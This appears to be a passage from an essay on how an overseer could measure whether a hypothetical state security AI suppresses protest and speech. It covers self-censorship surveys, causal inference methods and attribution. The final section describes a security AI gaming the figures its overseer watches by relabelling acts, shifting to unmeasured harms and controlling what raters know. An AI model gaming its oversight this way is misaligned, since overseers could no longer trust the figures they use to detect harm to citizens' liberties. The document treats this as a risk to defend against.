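The longest American series began in 1954, during the anti-communist Red Scare, when the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked people whether they felt "as free to speak your mind" as they used to. Only 13% said they felt less free. In 2020 the figure was 46%, according to Gibson and Sutherland's *Keeping Your Mouth Shut* (2023). WashU's *Free speech?* reports that education was the strongest predictor. Among people without a high school diploma, 27% censored themselves, compared with 45% of those with at least some college.

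These figures do not show that Americans were freer in 1954. Stouffer's question has the same weakness as a rolling baseline. People answer it by comparing the present with their own past, so someone who fell silent ten years ago and got used to it could truthfully report no change.

Gibson (2025), in *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind*, asked people a more specific question: how worried they were about expressing their political views in each of five settings. In 2022, 45% were at least slightly worried about expressing them with their immediate family, and 49% with close friends. Only 23.5% had no worries in any setting, compared with 72% in 1987, though the question's wording had changed slightly.

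The averages also don't show that the gap between black and white Americans reversed. In 1987, 23% of black Americans and 13% of white Americans were reluctant to speak about politics with co-workers. By 2022, the figures were 44% and 57%.

### Counting refusals

Some frightened people choose "don't know" or refuse to answer rather than admit their fear or lie about their opinions. People also do this when a question is difficult, so researchers have built an index that subtracts the refusal rate on neutral questions from the rate on sensitive ones. If 12% won't say whether they trust the government and 5% won't say how satisfied they are with their lives, the index is 7 points.

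In data from the World Values Survey, which covers about 100 countries, this index averaged 2.2 points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. China scored high in three successive surveys, but most authoritarian countries scored within the normal range for democracies. Countries with more repressive governments did not reliably score higher.

Fear may be less common than outsiders assume, but an index based on refusals to answer could also miss it, because a frightened person who knows what the government wants to hear can say it. People in Saudi Arabia, for example, have given very favourable answers about their government and seldom refused to answer. *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* criticises the use of refusals to measure self-censorship.

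Different people also hide their views in different ways. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compared four studies of Chinese surveys. People with more education and money were less likely to refuse sensitive questions but more likely to give false answers. Poorer and less educated people may sometimes have refused because they didn't understand the question. The choice of questions matters too. *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* (Baik and Shen, 2025) points out that researchers usually rely on their own knowledge to decide which questions are sensitive, without testing it.

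### Hiding the answer in a total

In a list experiment, nobody has to reveal a sensitive answer. The overseer of the invented AI could show a random half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half would see the same four and a fifth: "I have avoided a lawful protest because I was afraid of the authorities." If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of people have avoided a protest out of fear.

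Li, Lü and colleagues analysed a 2015 list experiment in which interviewers asked 12,156 people in China how many groups on a list they trusted. Every list included doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, and half the lists also included county or district officials. The results implied that 23.4% of people trusted the officials (95% interval 18.4% to 28.4%). When a survey asked directly a year earlier, 37.8% said they did (95% interval 37.1% to 38.5%).

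Part of that gap may come from differences between the surveys. The direct question used a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted scores of 6 or more as trust. But online surveys in China in 2020, which asked about fear itself, also found a large gap. Among people who said they would not protest against the government, only 8% said outright that they were afraid of the consequences. List experiments suggested that fear kept about 40% of all respondents from protesting.

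A list doesn't fully hide people's answers, because anyone who agrees with all five statements reveals the sensitive one, and some people may suspect the list's purpose. The two methods can also give different results for reasons other than fear. Where criticism is fashionable, a direct question can exaggerate it. In Japan, 45.1% of respondents agreed that the mass media harm society when asked directly, but a list experiment put the figure at 29.7% (Asia Research News, 2026). If complaining about the security AI became popular, people might similarly claim to be more afraid than they were.

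### How many people to ask

The protection that a list gives makes its results much less precise. Suppose the share of people who censor themselves rises from 30% to 33%, and the overseer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For a direct question, the number of people needed in each wave of the survey is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

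where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and 7.85 is the constant for those two error rates. With 0.30 and 0.33, the answer is about 3,800.

In a list experiment, each wave's estimate is the difference between the averages of two half-samples, so a comparison of two waves involves four averages. Each contributes its own sampling error. If the item counts have a standard deviation of *s*, the number needed is

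*n* = 7.85 × 8*s*² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

If *s* is 1, that comes to about 70,000 people per wave, more than 18 times as many. The overseer may need even more. With a standard deviation of 1 and a simple random sample, the Chinese list experiment would have had a margin of about 3.6 points either way, but the actual margin was 5 points. If the overseer's survey were equally imprecise, it would need roughly 140,000 people per wave.

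A list experiment is therefore poorly suited to tracking small changes and works better as an occasional check on whether people answer direct questions honestly. With 3,800 people, its margin of error is about 6.4 points, so it could show that a figure of 12% from direct questions was badly wrong if the true figure was 30%.

### Who people think is listening

What people are willing to say also depends on who they think will hear it. Afrobarometer, an independent research network, asks respondents who they think sent the interviewer, and many name the government. Tannenberg (2022), in *The autocratic bias*, used this question to compare the answers of more than 228,000 people in 37 African countries. An earlier version, *Autocratic trust bias*, covered 36 countries and found that in the more autocratic ones, people who named the government answered questions about their relationship with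 the state differently from other respondents. It found no such difference in more democratic countries, or on apolitical questions in any country.

Fear would produce this pattern, but these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so people who think the government sent the interviewer may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust the government. The evidence is also mixed. In eight African countries, people who believed the government was behind the survey did not answer sensitive questions in a systematically different way.

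An official's presence during a survey can also affect people's answers. *Reticence or Theatrics?* (2025), a thesis, found that the presence of local officials led people to overstate their trust in local government and to report less unfair treatment and less conflict with the authorities. An overseer that is a state body should therefore be careful about sending its own staff to people's homes.

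#### The experiment in Kazakhstan

Karpa (2026) tested the effect of surveillance on survey answers more directly in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*. Kazakhstan's government monitors social media, and in 2019 it made people install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic. In January 2022, mass protests ended in thousands of arrests and hundreds of deaths.

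In November 2023, 5,025 people completed an online survey there. Karpa recruited them through social media advertisements and weighted the results by age and sex. A randomly chosen third read a text saying that the government might be able to access information about their online activity. Another third read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and the rest read only ordinary instructions. Everyone then said whether each of four things was generally justified, or chose "prefer not to answer". Three of the four questions were politically sensitive.

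| Question | Refusals after ordinary instructions | Change after the surveillance text | Change after the privacy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in protests for political change | 28.6% | +4.0 points | +0.8 points |
| Helping Russia avoid Western sanctions | 31.7% | +2.5 points | −0.6 points |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 31.6% | +3.2 points | +0.7 points |

Across the three questions, the surveillance text raised refusals by 3.3 percentage points after weighting. Most of the evidence comes from the protest question. The effect on the sanctions question was not statistically significant on its own, and the effect on the invasion question was only marginally significant. The text had no effect on the fourth question, about working more than 50 hours a week, so it did not simply make people less willing to answer questions in general.

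The published standard error is 0.9 points, about what 15,075 independent answers would give. But each person answered three sensitive questions, and someone who refuses one is probably more likely to refuse the next. Even if every person had treated all three alike, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and the overall effect would still be statistically significant, though barely.

About three quarters of the effect came from the third of participants who followed foreign media. The surveillance text raised their refusals by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that better-informed people have a clearer idea of which opinions are dangerous. But the participants who followed foreign media were less likely to refuse in general, so another explanation could not be ruled out from this experiment: the others may already have been so cautious that a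 reminder could hardly change their answers.

The privacy text had no measurable effect. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, though the text may also have been too similar to the ordinary instructions. In either case, an overseer can't assume that a promise of confidentiality will make frightened people speak freely.

The 3.3 points measure how much one reminder adds to refusals in a country where people already know about surveillance. They do not measure all the self-censorship that surveillance causes there, because some of the roughly 30% who refused without a reminder may also have been afraid.

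### Fear of the state and fear of other people

People may honestly report censoring themselves for reasons that have nothing to do with the state. Gibson and Sutherland suggest that Americans mainly fear losing friends, family and neighbours, and they found only a weak link between self-censorship and perceived government repression. If the invented country became more polarised after its AI started work, the Stouffer question could show a large rise in self-censorship that the AI had not caused.

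*Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey for the Freedom Forum that asked about different fears separately. Of 813 Americans, 65% said they were afraid to speak freely. The most common reasons were violence (42%), tension with family and friends (37%) and being perceived in a certain way (33%). On a separate question, 27% said that fear of government punishment or retaliation made them afraid to post controversial thoughts online. An overseer who used the 65% to measure state suppression would greatly overstate how much the state suppresses speech.

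The overseer should ask about conduct before asking about its cause. The first question could be, "In the past six months, was there a lawful protest, donation or post that you considered but decided against?" Anyone who says yes then gets questions about possible causes and can agree with more than one.

| Possible cause | Question |
|---|---|
| The state | Did you think a public authority might record it or take action against you? |
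| Employers | Did you think it might harm your job or your chances of getting one? |
| People they know | Did you think family, friends or neighbours might think less of you? |
| Online crowds | Did you think strangers might attack or threaten you online? |
| No fear | Did you lack the time, the money or the interest? |

The causes can overlap. An organiser may fear dismissal because an employer might find out about the watchlist. A follow-up question about how the employer would find out could keep the overseer from treating the state's part in this fear as a purely private matter.

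A survey would benefit from adding a set of questions that researchers have already tested. *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) presents separate sets for surveillance by governments and by companies. The government version has 26 questions, and a short version has nine. In a survey of 415 people, the short versions were as reliable (giving consistent results) and valid (measuring what they should) as the full ones. That survey could not establish whether the scale tracks changes over several years, or whether people answer it honestly in a country where they fear the government.

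A survey question can also start by naming surveillance as the cause of self-censorship. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reports a Swiss survey of 898 internet users. The researchers told respondents that online surveillance deters some users from certain activities, then asked how often this applied to them. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the average was 2.4 for searching for sensitive information, 3.0 for expressing interests, feelings or opinions, and 3.2 for sharing information about themselves.

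This wording makes self-censorship easier to admit, but it also suggests an answer. The participants had also just spent six weeks in an experiment that repeatedly showed them articles about surveillance, which may have raised their scores. The comparison between activities is therefore more useful than the averages. People who noticed surveillance more often reported more self-censorship, but the links were weak, with standardised effects between 0.09 and 0.16 (1 would be a very strong link).

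### Following the same people

In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people repeatedly. Because some people are always more cautious than others, comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes a lot of noise. If answers in two waves have a correlation of 0.5, researchers can detect the rise from 30% to 33% with a panel of about 1,900 people, half as many as they would need in each wave with separate samples.

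*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week Swiss experiment in which 827 people received a news article on a sensitive topic up to 19 times. Each time, the researchers randomly assigned them a version that did or did not mention surveillance. For instance, one article covered new abortion bans in American states, and its surveillance version also described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that someone could use the data against them.

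After receiving the surveillance version of an article, people were less comfortable sharing an opinion on the topic, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they were comfortable searching for information fell by 13%, and the odds for disclosing something about themselves fell by 23%. People who received more surveillance articles overall were not clearly less comfortable than those who received fewer, but most people received similar numbers, so this comparison could easily have missed an effect.

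The surveillance versions of the articles raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, while their comfort with sharing opinions fell much more. Other differences between the articles may therefore explain part of the result.

Panels may also correct for some dishonesty. If someone always understates their fear by the same amount, the change between their two answers is still accurate. Li, Lü and colleagues found tentative evidence that comparisons within individuals reduce this kind of bias. But a security AI could make people more inclined to hide their fear, so the correction could fail when the overseer needs it.

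Frightened people may also leave the panel. Suppose 300 of 1,000 members report self-censorship in the first wave, and 330 would do so in the second, but 60 of those 330 drop out. The second wave then shows 270 out of 940, or 28.7%, so self-censorship seems to have fallen even though it rose. The overseer should also interview a fresh sample in each wave and publish the dropout rate.

### Exposure and people who have stopped noticing

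Exposure questions cover what people have experienced or heard of. Has the AI ever frozen your account? Do you know anyone who believes they are on a watchlist? Have you heard of either happening to someone who supported a protest? If self-censorship rises mainly among people who say yes, the AI is a more likely cause than a general change of mood. This is only a clue, because politically active people are more likely both to have encountered the AI and to have something to hide.

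Self-censorship is hardest to measure in people who no longer notice it. The legal scholar Jon Penney says that surveillance is shaping "the baseline of how we live", according to Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026). Someone who no longer thinks of protesting doesn't decide against it, so they can truthfully deny any self-censorship in a survey.

| Share of adults (invented figures) | Before the AI | Five years later |
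|---|---|---|
| Considered joining a protest | 40% | 10% |
| Considered it but stayed away out of fear | 20% | 5% |
| Joined a protest | 20% | 5% |

Reported self-censorship has fallen by three quarters here, but so has protest. An overseer who published only the middle row would announce an improvement. The overseer needs all three rows, although the first could also fall because people have less to protest about.

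Hypothetical cases can help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could describe a neighbour who wants to organise a lawful march against a new mine, then ask respondents what would probably happen to the neighbour and what they would advise. People who have never considered marching can answer this, and if many of them advise against it because of what the authorities might do, contentment is not the whole explanation. Search and reading data can also reveal changes that people don't notice in themselves.

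### A survey for the invented country

The first wave has to happen before the security AI starts work, because people can't reliably remember later how free they felt. After that, the overseer could repeat the survey every six months. A university should run it and store the answers where neither the AI nor its operators can reach them. The panel requires contact details, which the university should keep separate from the answers.

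Each wave could survey 3,800 adults, 1,900 from the panel and 1,900 new. If the correlation between waves is about 0.5, the panel alone can detect a rise from 30% to 33%. Comparing the new respondents with the panel would reveal a gap as small as about four points between the panel and the public.

The overseer would still learn almost nothing from this national sample about the movement against the mining law. With 10 million adults in the country, a random sample of 3,800 would probably include none of the movement's 300 active members. The overseer needs a separate survey of people active in campaigns. Organisations could pass single-use links to their members, so that the university never holds a membership list. With 200 answers per wave, the survey could reliably detect a rise only if it were at least about 13 points, for example from 30% to 43%. With 2,000 answers per wave from many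 campaigns, it could detect a rise of about four points. The people who choose to answer may not be typical, so this survey is better for showing change than for estimating the share of all campaigners who censor themselves.

The national survey could include a list experiment in one wave each year to check the direct answers. To measure the effect of the sponsor, the overseer's staff could interview a random part of the new sample, with every interviewer saying truthfully who had sent them. If people refused sensitive questions more often from the overseer's staff than from the university's, that would show reluctance to talk to the state without anyone having to admit it.

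The interviewer should first ask what people did in the past six months, then what they considered but decided against, and why. The nine questions about government surveillance come next. Questions about freezes and watchlists should come last, because in Kazakhstan a single reminder of surveillance stopped some people from answering.

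## Finding out whether the security AI caused the decline

If surveys show more self-censorship and liberty scores are falling, an overseer still has to work out whether the security AI caused the decline and, if so, which of its acts mattered. The AI may also have reduced liberty without any overall decline, for example if it made protest harder while a new government relaxed the press laws. The overseer needs to know which acts mattered in order to choose a remedy, since abolishing the watchlist would do little good if nearly all the harm came from account freezes.

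Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI, so the overseer needs something to compare against, such as an earlier period, another region or a month when the AI was not allowed to act.

### Before and after the Snowden disclosures

The simplest substitute is the period before the change. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked about the agency's mass surveillance of the internet. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether the news changed what people read on Wikipedia.

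Penney chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism-related terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "Taliban", on a government list for monitoring social media. The articles had over 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19%, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

Averages can mislead if readership was already rising or falling. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

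views in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D*ₜ + *d* × *P*ₜ + error,

where *D*ₜ is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and *P*ₜ is the number of months since them. The sudden change is *c*, and *d* is the change in the monthly trend.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −995,000 (−34%) | +47,000 | +12,000 |
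| The same without "Hamas" | −694,000 (−24%) | +41,000 | −26,000 |
| The 30 most sensitive | −226,000 (−26%) | +26,000 | −12,000 |
| 23 on domestic security | −91,000 (−19%) | +3,000 | −4,000 |
| 34 on infrastructure | −13,000 (−2%) | −11,000 | −9,000 |

The trend turned downwards only when the article "Hamas" was excluded. That article usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 1.2 million in July 2014, during a war in Gaza.

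The domestic security and infrastructure articles are comparison groups, because few people would worry about being seen reading them. The domestic security articles still lost 19% of their views. Penney describes that fall as statistically insignificant, but his table gives a p-value of 0.010. When he corrected for neighbouring months tending to resemble each other, the fall shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while the fall for the sensitive terrorism articles was still 25%. The terrorism articles therefore fell by about 7 percentage points more than the domestic security articles without the correction, and by about 18 with it.

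Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, instead studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was. In the United States, searches that might interest the government fell slightly while searches in general kept growing. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it a "wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "escorts", although people in other countries did.

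The size of the effect on searches is uncertain. Penney reported it as 5% in 2016 and 4% in 2018, and one version of the paper put it at about 10% for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government. The dip lasted only a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*.

#### The dispute in court

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's research in a lawsuit against the NSA. Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, told the court that public awareness of NSA surveillance was "highly likely" to have had a large chilling effect on Wikipedia's users. The government hired a statistician to examine the data. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, raised these objections, among others:

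- Views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before the disclosures.
- Penney's model allowed for only one change of trend, in June 2013. A similar model could also "prove" a change after April.
- Wikipedia use usually dips in summer, when students are on holiday, and the model did not correct for this.
- The data left out mobile phones, which grew from about 12% of Wikipedia's page views to 32% during the study.
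- With a rough adjustment for phones, views in 2015 and 2016 were no lower than in 2012–2014.

*Recent research* (2017), in the Wikipedia editors' newspaper *The Signpost*, had also criticised the missing mobile views. If total readership had stayed constant, the switch to phones alone would have cut desktop views by 23% over the 32 months. But people switched gradually, so this could explain a downward trend better than a sudden drop. The summer dip should also have affected the comparison articles. The bombing is harder to rule out, because it probably drew far more readers to articles about bombs than to articles about bridges, and some of the June drop may be that interest fading.

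Penney (2019), in *Second Penney Declaration*, called Salzberg's analysis flawed. Penney also tested other months and found that a break in June fitted best. Salzberg, who offered no alternative estimate, replied that none of those models allowed for the bombing. He also pointed out that in the 2017 version of the search study, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant once Marthews and Tucker added more variables. Together, the two studies give some evidence of a chilling effect, but not a reliable estimate of its size or duration.

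The lawsuit failed because of government secrecy. In December 2019 a judge ruled that Wikimedia lacked standing to sue because it had not presented enough evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*. In 2021 an appeals court disagreed with that ruling but upheld the dismissal because continuing the case would have risked revealing state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2023, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

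#### Learning about surveillance

Both studies measured the effect of learning about surveillance. The NSA had been collecting data for years before June 2013, and people who didn't know about it had no reason to change what they read. If a security AI started a secret watchlist, reading habits probably wouldn't change until a newspaper revealed the watchlist. An exaggerated news report could cause a drop even if the AI had done very little.

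The overseer should therefore record two dates for each of the AI's powers: when the AI started using it and when the public found out. Account freezes can stop a march before anyone has heard of the AI, so their direct effects should appear soon after the AI starts using that power, while fear should appear after the public learns of it. If the public learns about several powers at once, this method can't show which one frightened people. Salzberg made the same objection about the NSA's various programmes.

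### Comparing regions that get the AI at different times

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that happened at the same time. A comparison group helps if both groups experience the same outside events. Suppose the invented country introduces its security AI in some regions a year earlier than in others. The table shows invented numbers of protests per million people.

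| Regions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (AI from the start of year 2) | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| Late (AI from the start of year 3) | 50 | 44 | 32 |

From year 1 to year 2, protests fell by 18 in the early regions and by 6 in the late regions, which did not have the AI yet. If the early regions would have lost 6 anyway, the AI caused the other 12:

(42 − 60) − (44 − 50) = −12.

This method is called difference-in-differences. With a before-and-after comparison, we would have attributed all 18 to the AI. Comparing the two groups in year 2 alone would have shown a difference of only 2, because the early regions had more protests to begin with.

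The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Parallel trends: without the AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The overseer can't test this directly, but can check whether they moved together for several years beforehand.
- No anticipation: people don't change their behaviour before the AI arrives. If organisers in the late regions hurry to march while they still can, the AI's effect will look too large.
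- No spillover: the AI in one region does not affect people in another.
- No other cause that affects only one group, such as a regional law.

Parallel trends also depend on whether the decline is measured in protests or percentages. The late regions lost 6 protests, or 12%. If the early regions would have lost 12% instead of 6 protests, they would have fallen to 52.8, and the AI's effect would be 10.8 protests instead of 12.

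In year 3, the AI arrives in the late regions, and protests fall by 12 both there and in the early regions. The early regions may still be losing protests to the AI as its restrictions accumulate, so comparing the two groups could wrongly suggest that the AI had no effect. Cumulative suppression makes this error especially likely, so the overseer should use only regions that don't yet have the AI as the comparison group. This is no longer possible once the last region gets the AI.

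### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments often introduce surveillance where they expect trouble, so parallel trends are unlikely. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *AI-tocracy*, which studies whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They combined 9,267 news-based records of protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with data on local government contracts for facial recognition.

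Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area below the level of a province) rose by one standard deviation, police contracts for the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The prefectures with the most facial recognition therefore tended to be those with the most unrest, so a simple comparison of prefectures could have made it look as if the technology caused protests.

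The researchers used the weather to get around this. They started with 18 measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and had an algorithm select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Most of the predictive power came from combining local weather with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then asked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more facial recognition:

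unrest = *β*₁ × AI + *β*₂ × weather + *β*₃ × (weather × AI) + controls.

The coefficient *β*₃ measures how much the technology weakens the link between weather and unrest. The estimates were 0.92 for *β*₂ and −0.23 for *β*₃. Where police had an average amount of facial recognition, an increase of one standard deviation in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more of the technology, the same increase raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. High-resolution cameras alone did not have this effect, but cameras and facial recognition together reduced the effect of the weather by more than half.

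Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference. This counts against the explanation that prefectures keen on new technology are simply better governed. Past unrest did not explain the result either.

The evidence is suggestive but not very strong. The estimate of *β*₃ was significant at the 5% level in only two of the four versions of the main model. Unlike the weather, equipment purchases are chosen by police departments, and those that bought facial recognition may also have adopted other repressive methods that the researchers could not see. The study also measured reported unrest, not liberty. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

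The overseer of a security AI could use the same approach with events that normally lead to marches, such as a mining accident or a sudden rise in fuel prices. If the same kind of event leads to fewer marches where the AI has been more active, the AI may be the reason.

### What breaks these comparisons

Spillover can bias the result in either direction. Suppose the movement's treasurer lives in an early region, and the AI's freeze on the treasurer's account stops marches across the country. If the freeze accounts for 4 of the 6 protests that the late regions lost in year 2, they would have lost only 2 without the AI. The AI's effect in the early regions is then a loss of 16 protests, not 12. But if people from the early regions travel to the late ones to march, the late regions have more protests than they otherwise would, and the estimate is too high.

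The overseer could compare late regions near the early ones with late regions further away. This might detect the effect of protesters crossing a regional border, but harm that spreads through a bank account or a television report about watchlists depends little on distance.

Deploying the AI where unrest is high also makes its effect harder to measure. A region that usually has 60 protests a year may get the AI after a year with 90. If the number then returns to 60, the AI seems to have prevented 30 protests, even though the number would probably have fallen without it. If unrest is still growing when the AI is deployed, the growth can hide real suppression.

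A new national law doesn't bias the comparison if it affects both groups equally. But a law against blocking roads may have a larger effect in cities, and cities may have got the AI first. The overseer can then check something the law doesn't restrict, such as donations to protest movements. If those also fell in the early regions, the law probably isn't the whole explanation.

The cause is hardest to identify when the AI starts work everywhere on the same day, because there is no unaffected group to compare against. Penney had a similar problem finding a true control group, since secret surveillance might affect anyone. The overseer may still be able to use the AI's own thresholds. Suppose the AI freezes accounts with a risk score of 80 or more. Account holders who score 79 and 81 are probably very similar, so if those at 81 are much less politically active a year later, the freezes are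 a likely cause. This method, called regression discontinuity, can show which of the AI's actions reduce political activity. But it covers only people near the threshold, and it misses fear that spreads to everyone.

### Planning a comparison in advance

The overseer can avoid some of these problems by deciding at random where or when the AI may act. Every such test carries a security risk, because an attack the AI would have stopped might succeed where or when the AI isn't allowed to act.

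#### Staggered rollout

In a staggered rollout, a lottery decides which regions get the AI first. This may do little harm to security if there aren't enough engineers to install it everywhere at once, because some regions would have to wait anyway. But attackers could learn which regions don't have it yet, and ministers may insist that the most threatened regions get it first. The overseer could leave those regions out of the lottery, but then the results would not cover the places where the AI is likely to be most active.

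A country with few regions can get only limited evidence from a lottery. There are 20 ways to choose three early regions out of six, so even if those three had the largest falls in protest, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. With four early regions out of eight, there are 70 possible draws. Chance would produce the same pattern only one time in 70, so it would be much stronger evidence.

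#### Randomised pauses

After the rollout, the overseer could randomly select regions and months in which the AI may not use one of its powers. Pausing account freezes in some places and permit delays in others would help show which acts contribute to the decline. In the invented example, the freeze led to the permit delay, so pausing freezes might prevent both.

The security risk of pausing a power depends on the power. If the AI can't delay permits for a month, some marches may be less safe. If it can't freeze accounts, money may reach someone who is planning an attack. A court could allow exceptions in urgent cases, but the overseer should still count those regions as paused when comparing results. Otherwise, the most dangerous cases would be left out of the paused group but not the group it's compared with.

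A secret pause gives attackers less chance to exploit it, but the overseer learns little about the effect of fear, because people don't know that the AI has stopped. A public pause might reduce fear but would be easier to exploit. In either case, a movement that has given up may not re-form within a month. Pauses are therefore likely to make cumulative suppression look smaller than it is. If protest recovers during randomly chosen pauses, that is good evidence that the AI caused the decline, but the AI may still have caused it even if protest doesn't recover.

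#### Synthetic comparison countries

A synthetic comparison doesn't reduce security, because the AI keeps working everywhere. The overseer combines several countries without such an AI into a weighted average that closely matched the invented country for years before the AI started. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced this method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, which they compared with a weighted average of other Spanish regions.

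Suppose a mixture of 60% country A and 40% country B tracks the invented country's score for freedom of association.

| Score from 0 to 1 (invented) | Before the AI | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Country B | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Mixture of A and B | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Invented country | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The invented country lost 0.07 more than the mixture. To see whether that gap is unusual, the overseer can repeat the calculation for each country without an AI, as if it had introduced one in the same year. If there are 20 such countries and all show smaller gaps, the invented country's gap is the largest of 21.

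But a new government or a national law, rather than the AI, could have caused some or all of the gap. National scores are also too coarse to detect the suppression of one small movement, and the method would stop working if most similar countries introduced security AIs of their own.

### When several actors cause the same loss

The AI may not be the only cause of the decline. Suppose the invented movement planned 12 marches and held none. The AI delayed permits, the government passed a law that let police refuse them, and a payment company closed the movement's account.

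Courts commonly use a "but for" test, under which an actor caused a loss if the loss would not have happened without the actor's actions. Shared-credit methods divide the loss among the actors instead. One of them, the Shapley value from game theory, adds the actors one at a time in every possible order and averages how many more marches each one stops when it joins. The table compares the two methods in three versions of the example.

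| What happened | Marches lost "but for" each actor | Shared credit for each actor |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor could have stopped all 12 marches | 0 | 4 |
| It took all three actors to stop any march | 12 | 4 |
| Each actor stopped four different marches | 4 | 4 |

Three actors can join in six orders. If any one of them could have stopped all 12 marches alone, the first to join gets all the credit. Each actor is first in two of the six orders, so its average credit is 4 marches. If stopping the marches took all three, the last to join gets all the credit, and each actor's average is again 4.

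Under the "but for" test, nobody caused the loss if any one of the three actors would have been enough to cause it. The AI's operators, the government and the payment company can each truthfully say that the marches would have failed anyway. Asking whether an act belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, as Parfit advises, avoids this mistake. If it took all three actors to cause the loss, each is responsible for 12 marches under the test, which adds up to 36 when the movement lost only 12.

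Shared credit always adds up to 12, but it is the same in all three cases, so the overseer can't use it to work out what would happen if the AI stopped. Stopping the AI would restore no marches in the first case, all 12 in the second and four in the third. The overseer should publish both figures, because the "but for" figure is better for deciding whether stopping the AI would help, and shared credit is better for describing the AI's part in the harm.

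A randomised pause measures the "but for" effect, because the other actors carry on as before. Shared credit is harder to estimate, because the overseer would need to know how many marches would fail under each of the eight possible combinations of the three actors, and would probably never observe most of those combinations.

The calculation also changes if the government directs the AI. Suppose the payment company isn't involved and the AI delays permits only when ministers tell it to. If the police could have stopped all 12 marches without the AI, the government gets credit for 12 and the AI for none. If the police lack the staff to do so, neither the government nor the AI could have stopped a march alone, and each gets credit for six. The overseer therefore has to know what the police could have done without the AI and who ordered each act, which the action log should record.

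If the payment company closed the account because it had seen the AI freeze another of the movement's accounts, the closure is one of the AI's effects. If the company was applying its own rules and would have closed the account anyway, the closure is a separate cause of the decline. The overseer can compare the dates in the company's records with those in the log. If the company decided to close the account before the AI's first freeze, that freeze cannot have been the reason.

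## Guarding the measures against gaming

Comparing dates works only if the company and the AI recorded them truthfully. A government or a security AI that knows which figures the overseer watches may game them, so that the figures improve but liberty doesn't. It can do this by switching to harms that nobody measures, relabelling acts, making cosmetic reforms, or controlling what raters and survey respondents know.

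### Harms that nobody measures

Electric shocks, ice, noise and stress positions can cause great pain but leave few marks, so victims have little to show a judge or a reporter. In *Civic power and violence*, Rejali (2004) argues that such methods are more typical of democracies because the public there monitors officials, whereas a dictator may want people to see the wounds. His book *Torture and Democracy* names the United States, Britain and France as the pioneers of these techniques, according to Reed College.

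A history like this can show that methods changed. The monitoring probably also prevented some torture, but the history can't show how much. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* reports that countries with effective courts are less likely to commit such abuses, though the courts also give officials a reason to hide torture instead of stopping it.

Killings can also take the form of forced disappearances, in which agents secretly seize someone and deny knowing where the person is, so there may be no body and no recorded killing. Payne and Abouharb found in *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the strategic shift to forced disappearance* (2015) that governments that had joined the covenant were more likely than others to switch from killings to disappearances. Governments choose whether to join, so other differences between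 them may explain part of this result. According to Abouharb in The Conversation, a United Nations working group had 45,120 active cases from 91 states by September 2017. Criminal groups also use disappearances to keep homicide figures low, according to GI-TOC, a research organisation that studies organised crime. An overseer who counted only homicides could therefore report an improvement while more people were dying.

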